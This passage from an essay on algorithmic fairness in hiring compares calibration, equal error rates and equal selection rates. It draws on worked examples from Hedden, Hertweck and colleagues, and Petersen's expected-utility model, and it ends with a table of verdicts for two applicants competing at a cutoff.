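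The reply is logically sound, but it only keeps a possibility open. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion is necessary, and a duty to treat people as individuals counts against every forecast in this debate. Even an employer who uses a cognitive test with one prediction line for everyone judges each applicant by how other people with the same score performed. Hedden also has a version of the argument without coins. It starts with any calibrated forecast of real behaviour, such as loan repayment, and assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. If one room happens to get more of the borderline cases, the error rates will differ, although nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

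The more serious weakness is that the coin example leaves out the history behind unequal outcomes. Hedden acknowledges that nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and that being there has no effect on how anyone's coin lands. Race and sex do influence schooling, work experience and the way supervisors assign work. Someone who thinks unequal outcomes matter because of that history can accept everything in the coin example without changing their view.

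Other philosophers doubt that even calibration is always necessary. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so no example can establish it as a general requirement. Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose a delivery firm requires a clean driving licence, and men with clean licences have more accidents than women with clean licences. A clean licence then indicates a slightly different accident risk for each sex, but few people would call the requirement unfair to women.

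Calibration also runs into a problem because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 400 people have a score of 60%, with 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If 50 of the Black women succeed, 70 of the Black men, 70 of the white women and 50 of the white men, the score is calibrated for both races and both sexes. But it is too high for Black women and white men and too low for the other two groups. An employer could calibrate for those four groups as well, but then someone could divide them by age or neighbourhood. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. A defender of calibration therefore has to say which groups count, and the obvious way to choose them is to ask which have suffered from discrimination, a history that the coin example left out.

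### Jobs and later opportunities

Arguments for equal outcomes start from the benefits of having a job. Besides wages, a job provides experience, references and contacts, which the next employer will count as qualifications. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, examines reasons to object when groups receive unequal shares of such opportunities, apart from any individual's complaint.

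The complaint becomes more serious when many employers use the same tool. At the call centre in the opening example, 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants got an interview. If five firms with those rates judged applicants independently, 97% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants would get at least one interview, a ratio of 0.86. If all five firms used the same scores and the same cutoff, they would reject the same people every time, and the figures would stay at 50% and 30%. A shared imperfect test can therefore shut a rejected applicant out of a whole occupation instead of a single job, which is partly why people worry about software used by thousands of employers.

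### When past injustice caused the gap

Another argument for equal outcomes concerns the origin of the gap between groups. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate two ideas that Friedler and colleagues had combined as "we're all equal". Groups might be equally able now, or they might have been born with equal potential and later developed unequal abilities. Hertweck and colleagues call whatever happens between birth and the present "life's bias". In their hiring example, every group has the same potential for sales work, but members of one group have less money and take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. By the time they apply, their qualifications really are worse.

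If it is unfair to lose a job because a test measured you badly, it seems equally unfair to lose one because of disadvantages you couldn't control, since you aren't responsible for the result in either case. This suggests that a tool should select groups at equal rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or an injustice has affected people's abilities. The rule specifies injustice because not every difference in upbringing is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention parents who read to their children at bedtime. Some philosophers think the resulting advantage is fair, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others.

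Hertweck and colleagues find this rule natural but argue against it with a hypothetical case. Discrimination has forced mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often develop a severe disorder before birth. A treatment given during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which babies need it. Doctors therefore treat more babies from the polluted neighbourhoods. Equalising the treatment rates would mean withholding the treatment from a baby who needs it or giving migraines to one who doesn't. Nobody has any reason to want equal rates here, even though an injustice caused the gap.

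Their other example is the reverse. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones wherever they will save the most lives. One group lives mainly in the crowded city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because people mildly prefer neighbours like themselves and not because of any injustice. City residents are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the algorithm should move towards equal rates even though it will save fewer people. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the medical one.

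Hiring is more like the flood than the treatment, because nearly every applicant wants the job, including those who would do it badly. Unlike rescue, though, a job requires ability, because an employer hires people to do something for others. If ability gives someone a stronger claim to a job, applicants' claims aren't equal. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that we can't settle the matter by looking only at the cause of a gap, and that we also need to consider who gains and who loses from each decision.

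The two sides disagree most deeply here. Hedden rejects equal selection rates partly because a perfect forecast would violate them whenever base rates differ, and a perfect forecast is presumably not unfair. Someone who thinks an injustice produced those base rates can reply that a perfect forecast would reproduce the injustice. Hedden agrees that this would be bad, but would blame society or the decision rather than the forecast. Hedden draws a comparison with congestion charges, which reduce traffic but weigh more heavily on poorer drivers. A government can keep the charge and offset that burden by cutting poorer people's taxes. For risk scores, Hedden's suggested remedies include reparations and even different cutoffs for different groups.

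So a defender of calibrated scores can support equalising outcomes when decisions are made. The 1991 ban prevents American employers from doing this openly with test scores, and few can change the tax system. Hedden recognises that changing the algorithm may be the best option when better remedies aren't available.

### Incentives to gain skills

People decide whether to train partly by whether they expect training to pay off, but both sides have so far treated applicants' abilities as fixed. Patty and Penn describe economic models in which two groups start out identical and become unequal because of what employers believe about them.

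Suppose the job is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than the alternative, and employers use a test that trained people tend to pass. At the ordinary cutoff, 80% of trained people and 20% of untrained people pass, so training raises the chance of a job by 60 percentage points and is worth $6,000. Employers believe that few members of group B have trained, so they trust a good score from that group less and set a stricter cutoff for it, which 26% of trained people and 1% of untrained people pass. Training then raises a group B member's chance of a job by 25 points and is worth $2,500. People who would have to pay $4,000 for training therefore take it if they are in group A but not if they are in group B, which makes the employers' belief true.

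An analyst who tested the employers' forecasts in both groups would find them accurate. Equal prediction can't detect this kind of unfairness, because the forecasts helped cause the results they predicted.

Requiring equal outcomes would not necessarily solve this problem. If employers equalised the rates by choosing at random within group B, training would not improve anyone's chances in that group. A very lenient cutoff, which 99% of trained people and 74% of untrained people passed, would reward training no better than the strict one. The incentive to train depends on how much training improves a person's chances, and that improvement is the same across groups when error rates are equal. This may be why *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) treats equal error rates as fairness to individuals, who each face a trade-off when they choose how to behave.

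The coin example leaves this out, because people can't influence how a coin lands. In room A, someone whose coin lands heads is 60 percentage points more likely to get a heads prediction than someone whose coin lands tails. In room B, the difference is only 20 points. If heads stood for a skill that people could acquire, those in room B would have a third as much incentive to acquire it as those in room A, and they would have good reason to complain.

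### What equal selection rates cost other applicants

The usual objection to equal selection rates is that they favour less qualified people. This is true whenever the groups' forecasts differ and the employer was already choosing the applicants with the best forecasts. The size of the wrong depends on how far apart the groups' forecasts are. In the earlier example with 467 places, equal rates moved 75 jobs from one group to the other. A typical person who lost a place would have been a better worker than a typical replacement about 54% of the time. In Cole's example, where the score gap was twice as wide, the figure is about 59%.

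Those odds are so close to even that a displaced applicant can't claim to have been clearly the better candidate. But the applicant still loses a job, usually without having caused the injustice the policy is supposed to repair. Defenders of equal outcomes can answer that the applicant's higher score may have come partly from that same injustice. That is more plausible for groups than for individuals. A poor white applicant who went to a bad school had no such advantage, and may lose the job to a Black applicant from a wealthy family.

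Critics also complain that equal selection rates don't address the causes of the gap. Hiring more people from a badly schooled group doesn't improve the schools, and it might make the problem easier to ignore because the company's figures would look fine. If the employer chooses carelessly from the group it wants to favour, more of those hires will fail, which could strengthen the prejudice the policy was meant to weaken.

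But people can also gain skill on the job. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) summarises a model by Hu and Chen in which employers of temporary workers must favour a disadvantaged group, while permanent employers hire whoever they expect to perform best. The temporary jobs are meant to give people the experience they need to get permanent ones. Such a policy addresses one cause of the gap and gives a reason to end the preference once it has worked. It would not help people whose disadvantage began with poor schooling and who can't catch up on the job.

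### Stating the value of each result

By the mid-1970s some testing specialists had stopped looking for a correct definition of fairness. Petersen and Novick argued in 1976 that criteria requiring parity between groups could justify the discrimination their supporters wanted to correct. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick preferred to treat selection as a problem of maximizing expected benefit, and to count reducing disadvantage as one of the benefits. Darlington's fixed bonus, proposed in 1971, was a similar idea. Darlington called it "cultural optimality" as opposed to "cultural fairness".

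Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, works out the mathematics both for an employer that can take as many people as it likes and for one with limited places. The basic idea is simple. Let p be an applicant's chance of success, b the benefit of hiring someone who succeeds, and c the cost of hiring someone who fails. Hiring the applicant is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

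So p must be greater than c/(b + c). If b and c are equal, the employer should hire anyone with a better than 50% chance of success. Now suppose society values a successful hire from a disadvantaged group 50% more, so b is 1.5 and c is still 1. The cutoff for that group falls to 1/2.5, or 40%.

When places are limited, the employer ranks applicants by p × b − (1 − p) × c. An applicant from the disadvantaged group with a 48% chance of success ties with one from outside the group with a 60% chance, since both score 0.2.

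The obvious difficulty is that the formula doesn't supply the 1.5, and an employer, a court and a rejected applicant would probably each choose a different number. But the other views also depend on such numbers. An employer that hires the applicants with the highest forecasts sets the extra value at zero, and one that equalises selection rates accepts whatever value the applicant pool requires. In an earlier section, equalising rates amounted to adding 0.25 standard deviations of performance to each forecast in one example and 0.5 in another. It's hard to think of a moral reason why the same person should receive twice the bonus because different people applied.

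The extra value also doesn't have to depend on race. If the aim is to reduce disadvantage, the employer could attach it to applicants who grew up poor or attended a failing school. This would answer the complaint about wealthy Black applicants and poor white ones, though it would probably close less of the gap between racial groups.

### Treating a gap as a warning

We can also avoid choosing by treating unequal outcomes as a reason to examine a tool, without assuming that the tool is unfair. Hedden allows that violating any of the ten rejected criteria may be evidence of unfairness, though the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the applicants.

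Failing the four-fifths rule may be weak evidence that a hiring tool is biased. Suppose one tool in five underrates a minority group, and 90% of those tools fail the rule. If only 20% of the unbiased tools also fail, a failure raises the chance that a tool is biased from 20% to 53%. But when a strict cutoff limits hiring to a small share of applicants, even unbiased tools usually fail. If 70% of them do, a failure raises the chance only to 24%. Employers with strict cutoffs should therefore expect to investigate many tools that predict equally well for everyone.

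*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) suggests a more selective test for flagging disparities. The test compares error rates, which tend to differ between groups whenever base rates do, and it allows a larger difference when the base rates are further apart. How much it allows depends on how much benefit society would lose by narrowing the difference. An auditor using this test would ignore a gap that could be narrowed only with a large loss of benefit, and flag one that the employer could have narrowed with little loss. That seems sensible, but the auditor again has to decide how much benefit is worth giving up, and has to trust the base rates.

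An investigation also doesn't settle what an employer should do if investigators find nothing wrong with the tool. If a sound test rejects twice as many Black applicants because their schools were worse, checking the test does not help the people it rejects.

### Two applicants at the cutoff

Suppose a white applicant and a Black applicant compete for the last place at the call centre, and the firm has so far selected Black applicants at a lower rate. In the first case, each has a 60% chance of success. In the second case, the white applicant's chance is 60% and the Black applicant's is 52%. The table shows which applicant should get the place under each view.

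| View | Both 60% | White applicant 60%, Black applicant 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prospects, equal chances; otherwise the higher forecast | Draw lots | White applicant |
| Equal selection rates | Black applicant | Black applicant |
| Equal rates only where injustice caused the gap | Black applicant if it did, otherwise draw lots | Black applicant if it did, otherwise white applicant |
| Expected benefit, with successful minority hires worth half as much again | Black applicant | Black applicant |
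| Treat the gap as a warning | Draw lots, then examine the tool | White applicant, then examine the tool |

When two applicants have equal forecasts, the employer can choose the Black applicant without lowering expected performance, though the white applicant loses an even chance of a job. Equal outcomes is easiest to defend in this case. Someone who holds Guion's view will still object, because two people who are equally likely to do the job well no longer have equal chances of getting it. Breaking ties this way also wouldn't do much to equalise outcomes. The call centre that interviewed 100 white and 60 Black applicants would have to move 20 places to equalise the rates, and it is unlikely to have 20 ties at the cutoff.

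When the forecasts are 60% for the white applicant and 52% for the Black applicant, half the time both would succeed or both would fail, assuming their results are independent. The white applicant alone would succeed 29% of the time, and the Black applicant alone 21% of the time. Hiring the Black applicant is therefore a small sacrifice, which an employer could reasonably make to reduce an unjust gap. An employer that put a value of 1.5 on a successful minority hire would stop making that sacrifice once the Black applicant's forecast fell below 48%. A requirement of equal selection rates sets no such limit, because the firm would have to keep choosing Black applicants until the rates matched, even if their forecasts were 45% or 30%.

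Every view in the table except strict equality of selection rates relies on the forecasts meaning the same thing for both people. If a 52% forecast for Black applicants should really be 62%, the employer is passing over the better candidate, and if it should be 42%, the employer is giving up more performance than it intended. Equal prediction therefore has the stronger claim as a standard for the score, provided the performance measure is sound. This doesn't mean the employer must always hire the applicant with the highest forecast. How much performance to give up for a more equal result is a separate decision, and the case for giving up some is strongest where the gap has an unjust cause and the loss is small.

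The call centre could also try to learn more about the two applicants. The duty to treat people as individuals is weak when an employer has a thousand résumés and no time to read them. It is stronger when two people are competing for one place, because a structured interview would take only an afternoon.
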